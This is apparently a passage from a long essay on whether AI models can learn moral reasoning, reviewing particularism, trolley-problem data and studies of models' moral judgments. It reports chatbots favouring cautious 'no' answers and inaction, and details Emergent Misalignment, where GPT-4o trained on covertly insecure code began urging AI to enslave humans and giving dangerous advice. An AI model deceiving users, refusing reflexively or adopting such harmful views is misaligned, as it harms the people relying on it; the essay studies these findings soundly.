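Jonathan Dancy goes further and doubts that a consideration has to count the same way every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates his view with a remark whose humor can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all, depending on the situation. If the remark is also offensive, its humor may no longer count in its favor, and if the mood is too gloomy, its humor may count for more. Dancy uses this idea, called holism, to argue for particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on principles.

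Defenders of principles, called generalists, reply that these changes may themselves follow rules. "Humor counts in favor of a remark unless the remark is offensive" is a principle, even though it makes the value of humor depend on the context. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any such principle would hold only as a "cosmic accident". But an accidental pattern would be enough for a model that learns from examples, as long as the pattern continued to hold. It matters more whether the list of exceptions is short enough to learn.

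In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that no list of ethical rules would be complete. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but must also notice when somebody's rights matter more. He claims that however subtle a set of rules is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong even to the person who wrote it.

McDowell supports this with an arithmetic example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone told to add 2 each time does so up to 1,000, but then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. As with quaddition, nothing they had written before ruled this out. McDowell concludes that even in mathematics, people continue in the same way because they share a sense of what is similar to what, not because a rule mechanically determines each step. Mathematics still differs from ethics in that a mathematician can state the rule and prove what the next number is. In a hard moral case,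 arguments can persuade people but cannot compel agreement as a proof does.

This view does not rule out learning ethics from examples. The pupils McDowell describes see a few cases, hear some explanation and then handle new cases without a formula. A neural network also learns without anyone stating a rule. But McDowell thinks such teaching works only because pupil and teacher share a human nature and a way of life, and a language model has only the text that people with this background have written. That text may be enough for some purposes, since McDowell thinks using ordinary words depends on the same background, and language models use ordinary words very well.

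Dancy has suggested that neural networks might help explain how people classify cases without principles. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* questions this suggestion, partly on the basis of small networks trained to classify moral cases.

Generalists also reply to both McDowell and Dancy that someone who reliably judges well in many kinds of new situations must be responding to a limited number of considerations that interact in regular ways. Otherwise, their success would be hard to explain. They may be unable to state the pattern, just as people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks. Some critics respond that even wise people may fail in completely new situations, so their success elsewhere does not require exceptionless rules. The dispute remains open, as does the question of whether examples reveal the structure of moral judgments.

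### Two rules for a runaway trolley

Even if examples do reveal a structure, more than one rule can fit them. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another version, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In many studies, most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man.

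"Do not use a person as a means" fits both judgments, because the man's body stops the trolley, whereas the person on the side track plays no part in stopping it. "Do not kill by personal force" fits them too, if personal force means force from the bystander's own muscles. But if the bystander can flip a switch that drops the man onto the track through a trapdoor, the rule about means forbids flipping it and the rule about force allows it.

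In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tested such cases on people they recruited in public places in New York and Boston. Each person read one case and rated how acceptable the action was on a nine-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more acceptable.

| What the bystander does | Uses the man as a means? | Personal force? | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him off the bridge by hand | yes | yes | 3.9 |
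| Pushes him off with a pole | yes | yes | 4.2 |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | yes | no | 5.1 |
| Opens a trapdoor with a remote switch | yes | no | 5.0 |
| Diverts the trolley onto a loop, where his body stops it | yes | no | 5.9 |
| Diverts it onto a loop, where a weight behind him stops it | no | no | 5.9 |
| Knocks him off the bridge while running to a switch | no | yes | 6.3 |

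The trapdoor cases seem to favor the rule about force, since using the switch beside the man was significantly more acceptable than using the pole. But that rule fails in the last case, where the bystander kills the man by personal force and gets the highest rating. The rule about means fails on the loop, where whether the man or a weight stopped the trolley made no difference to the ratings. A combined rule, against intentionally harming someone by personal force, fits the ratings better. It also fits a further case, in which the bystander shoves the man off the bridge to get past him and the average rating is 5.0.

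Even the combined rule does not explain why the trapdoor is less acceptable than the loop. Partly for this reason, Greene (2016) calls the theory an approximation in *Solving the Trolley Problem*. As with the series 2, 4, 8, each new case can rule out some rules but leaves others that fit.

Averages also hide a lot of disagreement. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. On average across countries, 81 percent would divert the trolley, 72 percent would divert it onto the loop, and 51 percent would push the man. The order was the same in every country, but the percentages varied considerably. The sample is not representative, since about a third of respondents were young, college-educated men. Still, a model could learn this order from almost any country's answers, but its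 verdict on pushing the man would depend on whose answers it learned from.

A rule that predicts people's judgments perfectly could also be a bad moral rule. Greene points out that if a friend called from the tracks for advice, you would probably not ask whether he would have to push the man or could use a switch. People's judgments depend on personal force, but few would say on reflection that it matters morally. Greene concludes that we should trust some of these judgments less, and that doing so favors judging actions by their consequences. Others defend the distinction between means and side effects, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas.

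More ratings cannot settle whether personal force is a shortcut or part of the right moral rule. When a model solves a grid puzzle by sorting color codes, researchers can call its rule a shortcut because they know which rule the designers intended. In ethics, they have no known rule to compare against.

### What made mathematics learnable

Training on mathematics works well largely because a program can check the answers. In ethics, a program could instead check consistency, by testing whether a model gives the same verdict when only irrelevant details change. This would expose a model that changes its moral views to suit the person asking. But somebody has to decide which details are irrelevant, and people disagree about that in the trapdoor case. A model could also pass the test while being consistently wrong, for example by always putting the interests of rich people first.

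Mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct once they have checked it, and we can identify the experts by their proofs. Moral philosophers disagree about basic principles, and we have no independent way to tell whose judgment is best. Expert reviewers could still notice false assumptions, bad arguments or people whose interests the model had overlooked. But if their ratings serve as the reward, the model learns to give answers those reviewers approve of, which may not be correct.

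Reviewers could also grade the reasons a model gives, which would catch sensible verdicts based on bad arguments. This would work less well in hard cases, where a good argument may not convince everyone. The stated reasons may also have little to do with how the model reached its verdict, as with Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59. A model trained to give reasons that reviewers like might only get better at justifying its verdicts.

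Mathematics also has an unlimited supply of new problems with known answers. A program can generate endless variants of the trolley case by changing who is on the track and how many people there are, but it cannot generate the right verdicts. Replacing five people with two may change what the bystander should do, whereas changing the numbers in a word problem about toys does not change the method for solving it.

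The contrast between ethics and mathematics is not absolute. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to torture someone for fun, and no program can check whether a mathematical conjecture is interesting. Models may therefore learn the easy parts of ethics quite well, but people need the most help with the hard cases, where there is no agreed answer to train on.

### Three abilities called moral reasoning

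How much we can infer from mathematics also depends on what we mean by moral reasoning. It could mean predicting people's moral judgments, for example that most will accept diverting the trolley. Researchers can check such predictions with surveys, and a language model's training data includes a great deal of moral opinion. But a model can predict people's judgments accurately even when those judgments are wrong.

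Another ability is reasoning validly from moral premises. If it is always wrong to use a person as a means, and diverting the trolley onto the loop uses the man as a means, then diverting it is wrong. This is deduction, so skill in mathematics is most likely to carry over here. But the model also has to decide whether the man is being used as a means, and Awad and colleagues note that many people find it hard to say whether his death is intended or merely foreseen.

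The hardest ability is finding better premises. Many societies once accepted slavery, and a model that perfectly predicted their judgments, or reasoned flawlessly from their principles, would have accepted it too. To reject slavery, it would have had to question the examples it had learned from. The closest equivalent in mathematics is probably choosing new definitions and questions, where models have had only isolated successes. Mathematicians can at least judge a new definition by the theorems it leads to, but people judge a new moral premise partly by whether they can accept its consequences, and the judgments they rely on may be the ones that need correcting.

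## Do models that reason well about mathematics reason well about ethics?

The most direct test of whether mathematical ability carries over to ethics would be to train one copy of a model on mathematics and another on something unrelated, then compare their moral reasoning. Two studies have each done about half of this. One compared models with different kinds of mathematical training but gave them no moral questions, and the other tested moral reasoning after training on code.

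### What mathematical training improves

In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models on general tasks such as logic puzzles and questions about science and common sense. The effect of mathematical training depended on its form. One model improved on six of eight general tests after further pre-training on mathematical text, the method behind Minerva, while another improved on only four. Two models fine-tuned partly on short worked solutions did worse on six of the eight than the same model fine-tuned only on ordinary conversations.

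Training on long solutions, in which the writer checks and corrects the work, had a much better effect. Other researchers had made two models, LIMO and s1.1, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on at most about a thousand such solutions. LIMO's 817 examples were all mathematics, while s1.1's also included a few questions on subjects such as law and English. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the solutions for s1.1 and trained another copy of Qwen2.5-32B on the short versions.

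| Test | Before training (%) | LIMO (%) | s1.1, long solutions (%) | s1.1, short solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reading questions | 65.4 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 59.6 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 26.4 | 44.5 | 37.0 | 21.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 50.0 | 55.1 | 60.6 | 53.5 |
| Predicting what a program does | 69.3 | 77.5 | 65.9 | 52.1 |

The two versions of s1.1 learned from the same problems, so the problems cannot explain the difference. The tendency to work at length seems to have carried over. LIMO's answers to the logical reading questions averaged 2,303 tokens, up from 414 before the training, although the training included no such questions.

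Reinforcement learning on mathematics also raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the logical reading questions from 54.8 to 63.9 percent, but its science score stayed at 53.0 percent. A version with 7 billion weights hardly improved on the reading questions.

All of these tests have correct answers. In a logic puzzle, a model that keeps checking its work can discover that a guess contradicts a clue. In a moral dilemma, a model that reasons for longer might notice a person whose interests it had overlooked, but it might also just collect more arguments for its first verdict. The results therefore give some reason to expect models to reason better from moral premises, but no reason to expect them to choose better premises.

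### Training on code and on helpfulness

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested models on moral questions. They took a Llama 3.1 8B model that had received extra training on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals, then fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of generally helpful answers and another on 5,000 programming examples. A test of moral uncertainty included questions such as whether a space mission may kill 10,000 microbes on Jupiter's moon Europa if billions of others remain. Another language model graded the answers.

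| Fine-tuning | Animal welfare, English (%) | Moral uncertainty, English (%) | Moral uncertainty, three languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 58.0 | – |
| Helpful answers | 35.7 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Code | 65.2 | 71.9 | 51.2 |

The 25.5-point gap on the English questions about moral uncertainty is weak evidence that learning to program improves moral reasoning. The three-language test included the same 67 English questions, and there the code model led on them by only 2.8 points, which is not statistically significant. Seawell and colleagues attribute the lack of a gap in the three-language test mainly to poor answers in Hindi, but that cannot explain why the lead also shrank in English.

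The difference on animal welfare is more reliable, since it also appeared in other languages. However, the code model did not score significantly higher than the model before fine-tuning, so most of the difference comes from the drop after training on helpful answers. The helpful-answer dataset has known errors, and the model trained on it may have become worse overall, since it wrote garbled text in 2 of 20 sampled answers and its score on control questions also fell, from 56 to 22 percent.

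The experiment compared only two training subjects, so it cannot show whether training on code protects a model's values or training on this particular helpfulness data damages them. Code did not always protect them, since the animal welfare score fell by half, to 30.3 percent, after reinforcement learning on code. After reinforcement learning on helpfulness, it was 15.4 percent.

The grading also rewards mentioning moral considerations more than reasoning about them. When a rancher asked how to control wild horses, an answer that covered only logistics scored zero, while one that listed ethical concerns, fertility control and culling scored 100 percent. A model could do well on such questions by learning to bring up animal welfare, without getting better at weighing one consideration against another.

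### When is it acceptable to break a rule?

Researchers applied chain-of-thought prompting to ethics soon after Wei and colleagues introduced it. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) collected 148 short scenarios in which somebody might break a rule, along with the judgments of people in the United States. Of those asked, 88 percent would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar skip the line at a deli, but only 5 percent would let a traveler skip a line because their flight leaves in three hours. A second set of scenarios concerned damage to a neighbor's property, and a third used an invented rule against "cannonballing" into a summer camp's pool. The rule's purpose was either to keep splashes off the children's art or to avoid distracting them with noise.

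Jin and colleagues had InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, predict whether most people would accept breaking a rule. Before giving a verdict, the model answered a series of questions about the purpose of the rule and about who would gain or lose.

With these questions, InstructGPT's accuracy rose only from 64.4 to 66.1 percent. A program that always forbids breaking the rule would score 60.8. Its F1 score, which penalizes a model for giving the same verdict every time, rose more, from 53.9 to 64.5. Nearly all of the model's mistakes without the questions came from sticking to the rule when people would make an exception, but about a third came from being too permissive once the questions were added.

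Most of the improvement came from the scenarios about lines, where the F1 score rose from 42.4 to 62.1. On the invented pool rule, which the training text could not have covered, the score rose only from 50.5 to 54.0. The model was also worse than random guessing at judging whether an action fit the purpose of a rule, although the method depended on that step. In a small group of scenarios about a bathroom line, it tended to give similarly worded cases the same verdict (a correlation of 0.90), which looks like pattern completion, but across all scenarios the correlation was only 0.19.

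InstructGPT is now very old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. The design is still useful because it varies one rule in many small ways, as tests of altered mathematics problems do. Unlike those tests, where the correct answer follows from the problem, this one treats the opinion of a majority of Americans as correct.

### Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

*MoReBench* (2025) grades models' reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas without treating any verdict as correct. For each dilemma, experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for what the reasoning should include or avoid, such as noticing an affected person or explaining a trade-off. The 53 experts wrote 23,018 criteria in total, each with a weight from −3 to +3. A language model checks which criteria a model's chain of thought meets.

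To test whether the criteria favor one side, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas. The two sides' arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. So graders can use the criteria to credit good reasoning without deciding who is right, at least when they and the reasoners share roughly the same idea of a good argument.

Across 14 models, all from 2025, ethical reasoning scores barely correlated with scores on AIME 25, a mathematics competition, or on three other popular benchmarks (correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22). The models met 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 percent of those about connecting and weighing considerations logically. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is strong at competition mathematics, met only 27 percent of the logic criteria.

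This is the most direct comparison of the two abilities, but it does not show that they are unrelated. With only 14 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The models were also all fairly strong, and including much weaker ones might have shown that both abilities improve together.

The scores also depend on how much of the reasoning a grader can see. The researchers had the actual chain of thought for open models, but usually only a summary for closed ones. This gave the open Qwen3 models, which scored highest on logic, an advantage. Longer chains also have more chances to meet a criterion. Smaller models tend to write down more of their reasoning, and they often beat larger models from the same company. When the researchers adjusted for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families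 where they compared sizes.

A smaller set of 150 scenarios tests something closer to deduction. The prompt names a moral theory, and the model has to reason as that theory requires. Models did best with Kant's ethics of duty (65.9 percent) and Bentham's utilitarianism (64.8), which judges each action by the total happiness it produces. They did worse with Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0) and Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7), which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would accept. These differences suggest that applying a theory takes more than general logical skill. The models may know some theories better from training, or the criteria for some theories may be harder to meet.

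### Predicting judgments and giving advice

A model can rank actions roughly as people would but misjudge how strongly people feel about them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared predictions by two OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, with 940 people's ratings of 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the situations. The models rated bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better. The correlation can be high despite this exaggeration because it measures only whether the two sets of ratings rise and fall together.

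People nevertheless like models' moral advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated both on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

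This is good evidence that the advice seemed sensible to ordinary readers, but much weaker evidence that the reasoning was good, because nobody independently checked whether the raters were right. Training on human ratings may have just made the model good at winning approval. Style may also have raised the ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that style explains the high ratings in a similar study, which compared ChatGPT-4's moral explanations with those of university students.

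*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous moral dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. This may be because better logical ability favors a theory in which the model can add up harms and benefits. But the developers may also have changed the training in other ways, and two dilemmas are too few to establish a general trend.

### The same dilemma in different words

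Researchers have also tested whether models answer moral questions consistently. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on it instead. If those are the only options, anyone who answers "no" to the first should answer "yes" to the second. The models tended to answer "no" to both.

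In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, they first compared the models with 285 people on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would help more people. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

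A second experiment, with 474 new participants, used several logically equivalent versions of each dilemma. The models still showed both biases, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The same happened with everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. These biases are failures of consistency, not just unpopular moral opinions. These models could solve many mathematics problems that are much harder than recognizing that two questions are opposites, so they did not reliably apply their logical ability to moral questions.

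The bias seems to come from training models to be chatbots. In a final experiment, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, but the base model and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. People who rate a chatbot's answers may often like cautious refusals, which could teach the model that "no" is a safe reply. But the result comes from one family of models, and all four models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

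Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices changed when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral preferences do not hold up. A model that favors a certain label or position can appear to have a moral preference if the tester always presents the options in the same order with the same labels.

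### Do the stated reasons match the choices?

Samway and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, classified the reasons that models gave for their choices in more than 600 trolley problems. Consequentialist reasons appeal to outcomes, such as saving the most lives, while deontological reasons appeal to duties or rights. Models tended to appeal to duties in their chains of thought, but shifted towards outcomes when they explained a choice after making it.

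The shift does not prove that either account is false, because both kinds of reason can support the same choice. A doctor might think mainly about a duty to a patient and later mention the good result for the family. But the answer to which principle a model follows will depend on when someone asks.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without being able to reason that way, which they call moral ventriloquism. They gave 13 models six dilemmas with three kinds of prompt and had a language model sort more than 600 answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. People reason from punishment and self-interest at Stages 1 and 2, from social expectations and rules at Stages 3 and 4, and from abstract principles such as universal rights at Stages 5 and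 6.

About 86 percent of the models' answers fell into Stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20 percent for human adults, who are mostly at Stage 4. The average stage hardly varied between dilemmas. Some models also gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues consider typical of lower stages, a mismatch they call decoupling. It was most pronounced in mid-sized models such as GPT-OSS-120B.

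Much of this argument depends on Kohlberg's stages, which do not support it well. A stage describes the kind of reason a person gives, not what the person chooses. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, Heinz can steal a drug to save his wife's life. Someone can defend the theft by appealing to the right to life, or oppose it by appealing to principles that everyone should be able to rely on. *Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* used a test, designed for people, that reflects this distinction by offering arguments for and against an action at every stage. In a dilemma about workers who act against their company, ChatGPT 4.0 gave its highest rating to a Stage 5 argument against the workers.

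Kasat and colleagues, however, expect Stage 5 and 6 reasoning to accompany rule-breaking. By that measure, a model could look inconsistent for following a rule even if its reasons supported following it. For example, nearly all the models followed the rule in a dilemma about whether a doctor should tell the truth, and a patient's right to know is a good high-stage reason for honesty. To show that a model's justification conflicts with its choice, researchers would have to check whether that justification supports that choice.

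The similar stages across dilemmas are also weaker evidence than they seem. Kasat and colleagues say that a system that gives identical outputs for different inputs is not reasoning about the inputs, but only the models' stages were similar. Their choices depended on the dilemma. They nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and broken promise dilemmas, and nearly always followed it in the one about the doctor. A moral philosopher, too, might appeal to abstract principles in all six cases.

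There is also no good reason to expect a model to resemble the average adult. Kohlberg considered the highest stages better reasoning, and a model that had learned to reason from principles would differ from the human average in the same way these models do. The comparison is also uncertain. Kasat and colleagues base it partly on the Moral Machine experiment, which collected choices about whom a self-driving car should spare and did not measure Kohlberg stages. Their figures for Stage 4 also conflict. In one place they report it for 10 percent of all answers, but elsewhere only for about 11 percent of two models' answers, which would be less than 2 percent of all answers.

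Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may be circular, because developers reward models for the same language about rights and principles that earns a high stage. This supports the narrower conclusion that such language is poor evidence of moral reasoning. Whether the models can reason morally remains open, and Kasat and colleagues say settling the question would require looking inside the models.

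### Moral concepts inside a network

Studies of models' internal activity suggest that they represent moral concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, which examined two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights, found distinct internal patterns for concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed the models' answers, so the network uses them. Kasat and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Schacht and Lanquillon, who switched off neurons and identified clusters specialized for such concerns.

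A model can represent betrayal and cruelty as concepts, not just as words that tend to appear near "wrong". But having a concept of cruelty is not the same as reasoning well about it, because the concept has uses besides moral judgment, such as helping a novelist write a convincing villain. Researchers can find out what influences a model's verdict in a hard case, but not whether the network has weighed those influences correctly, because they have no known correct method to compare its circuit with.

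### From insecure code to harmful advice

Training on code can also worsen a model's moral behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw it doesn't mention. None of the examples discusses ethics or gives advice about anything but code.

The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for murderous dictators and dangerous advice to people who had asked for ordinary help. On eight questions the researchers selected, it gave harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way.

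In the most informative control, the assistant supplied the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a class on computer security. Training on these examples did not produce the harmful answers. The harmful answers therefore arose because the assistant in the original examples was secretly harming someone who trusted it, not because of the insecure code itself.

This is a kind of induction. As with the series 2, 4, 8, more than one rule fits the examples. "Put security flaws into code" and "harm the people you are supposed to help" both fit all 6,000. Only the second rule applies to a question about dictators or a request for ordinary advice, and the model partly followed it. No single example states this rule, just as none of the statements about City 50337 identified it as Paris.

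But the model may not have formed a new concept. It had probably learned in pre-training how a malicious character behaves, since stories and news reports contain many people who deceive and hurt others. Fine-tuning could then have made it more likely to act like such a character, which is closer to recognizing a familiar pattern than to inducing an unknown rule. Consistent with this, research summarized by Seawell and colleagues found directions in a network's internal values, called persona vectors, that track traits such as flattery. Fine-tuning on narrow material moved models along these directions in predictable ways.

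Either way, the model generalized across very different content. A person might see a flawed program and bad advice as examples of the same vice, and the model evidently connects them too. This is some evidence for the transfer argument's first premise, that models can abstract from examples, and the examples here concern conduct instead of numbers.

The fine-tuned model extended a harmful pattern to new situations, but it did not do so through ethical reasoning. The examples gave it no argument that harming users is right, and nothing suggests that it considered the question and changed its mind. The training strengthened a disposition, which then affected the model's answers, and nothing in the learning process depended on whether the pattern was right or wrong. People also have dispositions they did not reason their way into, and a kind person may help a stranger without thinking about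 principles. But someone who reasons about ethics can ask whether a disposition is good and resist it if it is not.

A similar process could improve a model's behavior. Training a model to be honest in a few kinds of situation might make it more honest in others, which would be valuable even if the model could not explain why honesty matters. To find out whether it could also reason about honesty, researchers would have to give it cases where honesty conflicts with something else, such as a promise to keep a secret. They would then check whether its verdict changes with the morally relevant facts but not with the wording alone.
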